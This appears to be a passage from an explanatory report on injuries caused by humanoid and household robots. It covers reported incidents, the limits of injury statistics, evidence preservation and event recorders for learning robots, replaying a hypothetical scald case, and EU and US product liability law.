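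Accounts differ on who was controlling the robot. According to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, the parents said that staff were operating the robot and it was not autonomous. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes pre-programmed moves and a boy who leaned in close during a spinning kick. Both accounts could be true, since an operator may start a fixed routine and then have little control over each kick. Enikos' *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί σε επίδειξη στην Κίνα* reports that the cause is unknown and that the robot took a few steps back, then continued its routine. Either it had not detected the collision or its software was not set to stop after one. Lim also mentions a G1 that injured a child with a swinging arm during a dance in March. If both robots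 were performing pre-programmed moves, keeping the audience out of reach would have prevented both injuries.

On 7 September, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, China, kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand a few seconds after he started its programme. He had to dodge another movement before he could pick up the control, according to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026). Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, citing Reuters, describes him as the robot's developer and reports that he was unhurt. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which the other reports do not confirm.

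RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) adds that the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. The sensor fault would involve adaptation if the robot had adjusted its own calibration during use, but none of the reports suggests that it had.

The third robot lost control in August at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*, its remote connection reportedly failed, and it fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers tried to hold it. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* attributes the movements to a technical malfunction, not to the robot acting independently. A lost connection does not fully explain the thrashing, because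 a robot with a working fallback should have stopped moving when it lost the signal. An investigator would want to know what commands the robot's own software sent to the motors after the signal disappeared.

A column in Mint reports that staff had to pin this robot down to switch it off, and calls for a physical switch that cuts the power for movement without relying on a network. The kick in Shaoxing is another reason for such a switch, because it knocked away a device that the operator might have needed to stop the robot. Cutting power to a standing humanoid is risky, but this one was already on its back.

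Adevărul also describes an incident in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, where a customer pushed a humanoid robot. The robot moved towards the customer and made kicking movements until staff stopped it. The article leaves open whether programming, contact sensors or a remote operator produced the movements. Investigators could probably settle that with a log of the operator's commands.

### Injuries from vacuums and mowers

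Household robots have caused worse injuries than these humanoids. On 2 July 2026, a robot vacuum exploded in a kitchen in suburban Perth, Australia, and started a fire that burned a 27-year-old man over about 75% of his body. Topky's *Upratovanie sa takmer skončilo smrťou*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that investigators provisionally blamed a fault in the vacuum. They had not established whether the lithium-ion battery or another electrical part had failed, and sent the machine for examination. Nobody was steering the vacuum, and a learned floor plan has no obvious connection to the fire. Investigators should still record the software version in case the software controlled charging.

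Robot mowers have injured infants. In Kleine Zeitung's *Bub in Kärnten von Rasenmäher-Roboter schwer verletzt*, a surgeon in Klagenfurt, Austria, describes how a mower caught an 11-month-old boy crawling in a garden. Surgeons operated on his foot for two hours and expected to operate again. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Mähroboter boomen, Zahl der verletzten und getöteten Tiere steigt*, the Austrian safety board KFV reports a case from 2024 that matches this one and another from 2025, in which a mower injured a three-month-old's hand. KFV calls such accidents rare but severe, and warns that the mowers' sensors do not always detect small or flat obstacles, which would be a limitation the mower already had when it was sold.

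Some hazards are purely mechanical. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 530 LawnBott robot mowers because a foot could get past the shield and the blades kept turning when someone lifted the machine (CPSC, 2008).

None of the published accounts of these accidents attributes an injury to something a robot learned after sale. In July 2026, the lawyer writing on Mondaq was still anticipating the first lawsuit over a serious home-robot injury. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that learned changes are harmless, because few robots with arms have been learning in homes for long, and an investigator who never compares a robot's settings with those it had at delivery would miss such a cause.

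### Why there is no injury rate

Nobody can turn these cases into an injury rate, because that would require knowing how many injuries went unreported and how long people spent near the robots. If N is the number of reported injuries, q the share of injuries that someone reports and H the hours of use near people, then

injury rate = N / (q × H).

Suppose five injuries from one kind of robot are on record. If between 10% and 100% of injuries get reported, and people have used the robots for between one million and ten million hours, the true rate could be anywhere from one injury per 20,000 hours to one per two million hours.

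The recorded cases are also a poor sample. A kick in front of an audience ends up on video, but a hospital may record a scald in a private flat as a burn from a hot drink, without mentioning a robot. Injury figures can also combine robots with other machines. Austrian hospitals treat about 920 people a year for injuries from mowers of every kind. Koskimäki and Sinikumpu (2026), in *Lawnmowers cause children serious injuries of the extremities requiring surgical treatment*, studied ten children who needed surgery for lawnmower injuries at a Finnish hospital between 2009 and 2023, and ride-on mowers had caused eight of the injuries.

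Recall notices do not show how much people used the machines. CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) gives the number of machines, about 5,000, and CPSC's *Aiper Elite Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* lists 17 reports of overheating, including one minor burn. Dividing reports by machines sold would count a vacuum that runs every day the same as one that stays in a shed.

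Testing a machine can show how badly it would injure someone without showing how often that happens. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* tested 18 robot mowers for harm to hedgehogs. It found that some models could kill a hedgehog, but could not establish how likely a hedgehog was to encounter a mower.

Robot accidents are better counted in factories than in homes. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* analyses 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 that injured operators during robot-related work, 355 of them in manufacturing. Calculating an accident rate would also require data on working hours.

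Reporting duties for consumer products are narrower. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires a manufacturer to notify the authorities of an accident that kills someone or seriously harms their health, but only once the manufacturer knows about it. In the United States, a company's duty to report substantial hazards also depends on what it has learned. Neither rule requires a family to report a spill or a manufacturer to publish hours of use. Regulators could ask for those hours, since a manufacturer could easily count them from its robots' logs.

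### Preserving the evidence

Suppose that late one October afternoon, the robot is bringing the woman in the example her tea at 0.5 metres per second when she comes out of her living room with her walking frame. The robot brakes, the mug tips and the tea scalds her forearm. Once someone has cooled the burn and called for medical help, the family should pause the robot without resetting it.

| What to keep | What it can settle | How it could be lost |
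|---|---|---|
| Versions of the policy, safety filter and fallback | Which software made the trip | An automatic update overnight |
| Learned settings and memory | Whether the speed differed from the last approved value | A reset, or more learning on the next trip |
| Sensor readings and motor commands | What the robot detected and how it responded | Newer data overwrites them |
| The company's remote-access and server logs | Whether an operator or an online model gave commands | Routine deletion |
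| The mug, rug, frame and layout of the hall | Load, grip and distances | Someone tidies up |

Under the monitoring plan described earlier, the robot returns to its last approved settings after an alert. If it does so before anyone copies the current settings, it erases the 0.5 value that investigators need to find. The robot should therefore save a complete copy first. Removing the battery may also destroy data that the robot holds only while it has power.

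The family should promptly write to the manufacturer, asking it to stop updating this robot and to keep its server records. The manufacturer usually has the only tools that can read the robot's data, and it also has an interest in the result of the investigation. Ideally, then, an independent engineer would watch the data being copied and record each file's checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if someone alters the file.

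### What the robot sensed and did

The investigator then puts the records on one timeline, correcting for differences between their clocks. This robot can travel 25 centimetres in half a second, so a small clock error could make a prompt response look late.

The investigator then follows the information from the sensors to the wheels. If the camera image shows the woman well before the software registers a person, the delay was in perception. If the software registered her in time but the policy kept the robot moving, the investigator examines the policy and why the safety filter did not intervene. If the filter ordered the robot to brake but it slowed less than ordered, the fault may lie in the brakes or the floor.

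A vision-language-action model leaves no readable list of reasons for a movement. An investigator could ask a robot that talks why it braked late, but the recorded inputs and outputs are better evidence, because the robot's reply would be newly generated text and might not match the calculation that moved the wheels.

### Replaying the trip without the learned change

To find out whether the faster speed mattered, engineers can replay the trip in a simulator at the learned speed and at the January speed. They should also replay it with and without the rug, which is new since January too. In this illustrative case, the woman appears 0.4 metres ahead and the brakes act after 0.3 seconds. The robot can brake at up to 0.4 metres per second squared on the bare floor without spilling a full mug, but at only 0.3 on the rug, because the rug has already set the tea swaying.

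| Speed and floor | Distance needed to stop without spilling | Distance to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s, bare floor | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.3 m/s, rug | 0.24 m | 0.16 m |
| 0.5 m/s, bare floor | 0.46 m | −0.06 m |
| 0.5 m/s, rug | 0.57 m | −0.17 m |

The robot's learned speed would have caused a spill even on the bare floor, but the rug alone would not have caused one. If the woman had appeared ten centimetres farther away, at 0.5 metres, the faster robot would have stopped on the bare floor with four centimetres to spare and spilled only on the rug. The accident would then have required both changes. Because a ten-centimetre difference in this distance can change the finding, the accident report should include the measurement's margin of error.

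The investigator also has to decide what "without the learned change" means. The table holds the distance between the woman and the robot fixed. But a slower robot that left the kitchen at the same time would have been further away when she stepped out. After six seconds it would have covered 1.8 metres instead of 3, leaving it 1.6 metres from her with ample room to stop. The slower robot avoids hitting her in both versions of the replay, which strengthens the conclusion. When the two versions give different results, the investigator should report both.

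Replays are harder when the robot has retrained its weights, because engineers need a saved copy of the earlier weights and cannot simply change one number. The policy may also choose movements partly at random, so engineers would run each version many times and compare how often each one spills. Recorded camera images are reliable only until the replayed robot departs from its original path. After that, the simulator has to generate the images, and its errors affect the result.

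If investigators find that the robot was going too fast, they still need to find out why. The log of changes should show that its speed rose after someone repeatedly thanked it, and the design documents should show why it had no speed limit for carrying a full cup. Without that limit, a robot of the same model could injure someone in another home, even if it learned its speed from a different person.

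### Event recorders and digital identities

An event recorder makes it possible to investigate an accident. It continuously stores recent data, overwriting the oldest. When triggered, it locks the data from just before and after the event, as a car's recorder does after a crash. A home robot's recorder should keep sensor readings, the policy's proposed actions, the filter's corrections, motor commands and any instructions from people, including remote operators.

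Storage is not a serious obstacle. A robot that records 500 four-byte values 100 times a second produces 12 megabytes of data a minute. Video from two cameras at five megabits a second each adds 75 megabytes a minute.

Choosing what triggers the recorder to save data is harder. A recorder that responds only to collisions would save nothing when tea spills from a mug without the robot touching anyone. Emergency stops and filter interventions should therefore trigger it too, and the woman should have a button that saves the last few minutes. None of these would help with a puddle that someone finds hours later, so the robot should also keep a full day of less detailed data, such as its speed and position. The recorder needs its own small power supply, and the policy should not be able to change the recorded data.

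Even a perfect minute of data from the recorder would show only that the robot was travelling at 0.5 metres per second. The investigator also needs the long-term log of learned changes to see that the speed had been 0.3 in January.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must keep the required data about safety decisions for a year. The requirement exists to let authorities check conformity, so it gives an injured person no direct right to the data. It may also not cover the tea habit, because that habit is not a safety function.

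A recorder's data is useful only if investigators can link it to the right machine. Digital identity schemes for humanoid robots, such as China's, address this need. A permanent identity could connect a robot to its maker, owner, replacement parts and past accidents, and help an authority find others of the same type. Because a learning robot's behavior changes over time, its entry in the scheme would also need a dated history of its software and learned settings, or a reference to where that history is held. In a private home, this history may reveal when a person eats, sleeps and takes medicine, so access should require a reason, such as an accident or a recall.

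### The scald under European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies through national laws to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 Directive still governs earlier products, so a robot first sold in January 2026 would come under the old rules even if it scalded someone in 2027.

Under both, the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. If the defect was a learned habit, the manufacturer would argue that the robot carried tea safely in January and became dangerous only in the woman's flat.

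The new Directive weakens that argument considerably. It counts software as a product, and courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A recital, which explains the Directive's purpose, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The defence also fails if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

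The woman could argue even more simply that the robot was already defective when it left the factory in January, although the effect only appeared in October. Its learning program rewarded speed without considering spills, and it had no speed limit for carrying a full cup. The manufacturer could reply that the robot never exceeded its certified maximum of 0.8 metres per second. But the laboratory tested that maximum with an empty tray, so the certificate is weak evidence that the robot could carry hot tea safely at that speed.

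The manufacturer might also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence that some countries may restrict. This defence is unlikely to succeed here, because the relation between speed and stopping distance is basic physics. It would be more plausible if retraining on towels had damaged a skill in a way that no known test could have found.

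The new Directive helps most with evidence, which is often the main obstacle to a claim. If the woman presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with trade secrets protected. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective, although the manufacturer may rebut this. A court can also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can request evidence too, which is another reason for the family not to reset the robot.

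A claimant normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. The Machinery Regulation requires recorded data to be kept for only one year, so if a family waits to sue, the data may be gone.

The manufacturer would probably not owe the mother any less because of her daughter's rug, even if the instructions prohibited loose rugs. Under the Directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, though the injured person's own fault can. Thanking the robot for bringing tea would be hard to call a fault, particularly if the mother had not been told that her thanks would make it go faster.

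### The scald under American law

American product liability is mostly state law. A lawyer writing on Mondaq considers claims for design defect, manufacturing defect and failure to warn, and finds that none fits a learning robot cleanly. In a design defect claim, for example, it is unclear which design the claimant is challenging if the robot's decisions have changed since she bought it.

For the tea habit, that difficulty seems manageable. The claimant can challenge the learning method and the lack of a speed limit, both of which the manufacturer decided on before sale. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. She could propose a mug holder with a lid, or a limit of 0.3 metres per second when the robot carries a full cup, since it stops in time at that speed in every replay. The case would be harder if the change were in retrained weights,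 because her experts would first have to show what had changed.

A unit has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its intended design. A faulty battery or a worn sensor could qualify, but this robot learned exactly as its makers intended. According to Mondaq, one robot may also combine parts and models from several companies, so tracing even a hardware failure may take costly forensic work.

The lawyer thinks failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring now. The woman's claim would depend on whether anyone told her that the robot might carry hot drinks faster over time, and how to undo the change. A sentence in the manual that the robot "adapts to your preferences" would hardly convey that. Many states also expect manufacturers to warn of some dangers they discover after sale, so spills in other homes before October could strengthen her claim. She would still have to show that a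 proper warning would have changed what she did.

Claimants in the United States obtain internal records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The lawyer on Mondaq expects them to need the robot's decision logs, sensor data and the exact version of the model. He also expects manufacturers to resist disclosure and blame users for misuse or poor supervision, and compares this with the early lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot. Unlike the European Directive, many states' laws also allow a jury to assign part of the fault to someone else, such as the daughter who laid the rug, and reduce the manufacturer's share accordingly.

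Winning a claim does not guarantee payment, because the manufacturer may be a small company with limited insurance. Mondaq warns that insurers may not have considered robots that change after sale when they wrote product liability policies, and that many policies leave it unclear whether they cover injuries caused by AI. A homeowner's policy might cover a visitor injured by the robot. Before the grandchild's first visit, the family could ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers injuries caused by something the robot has learned.
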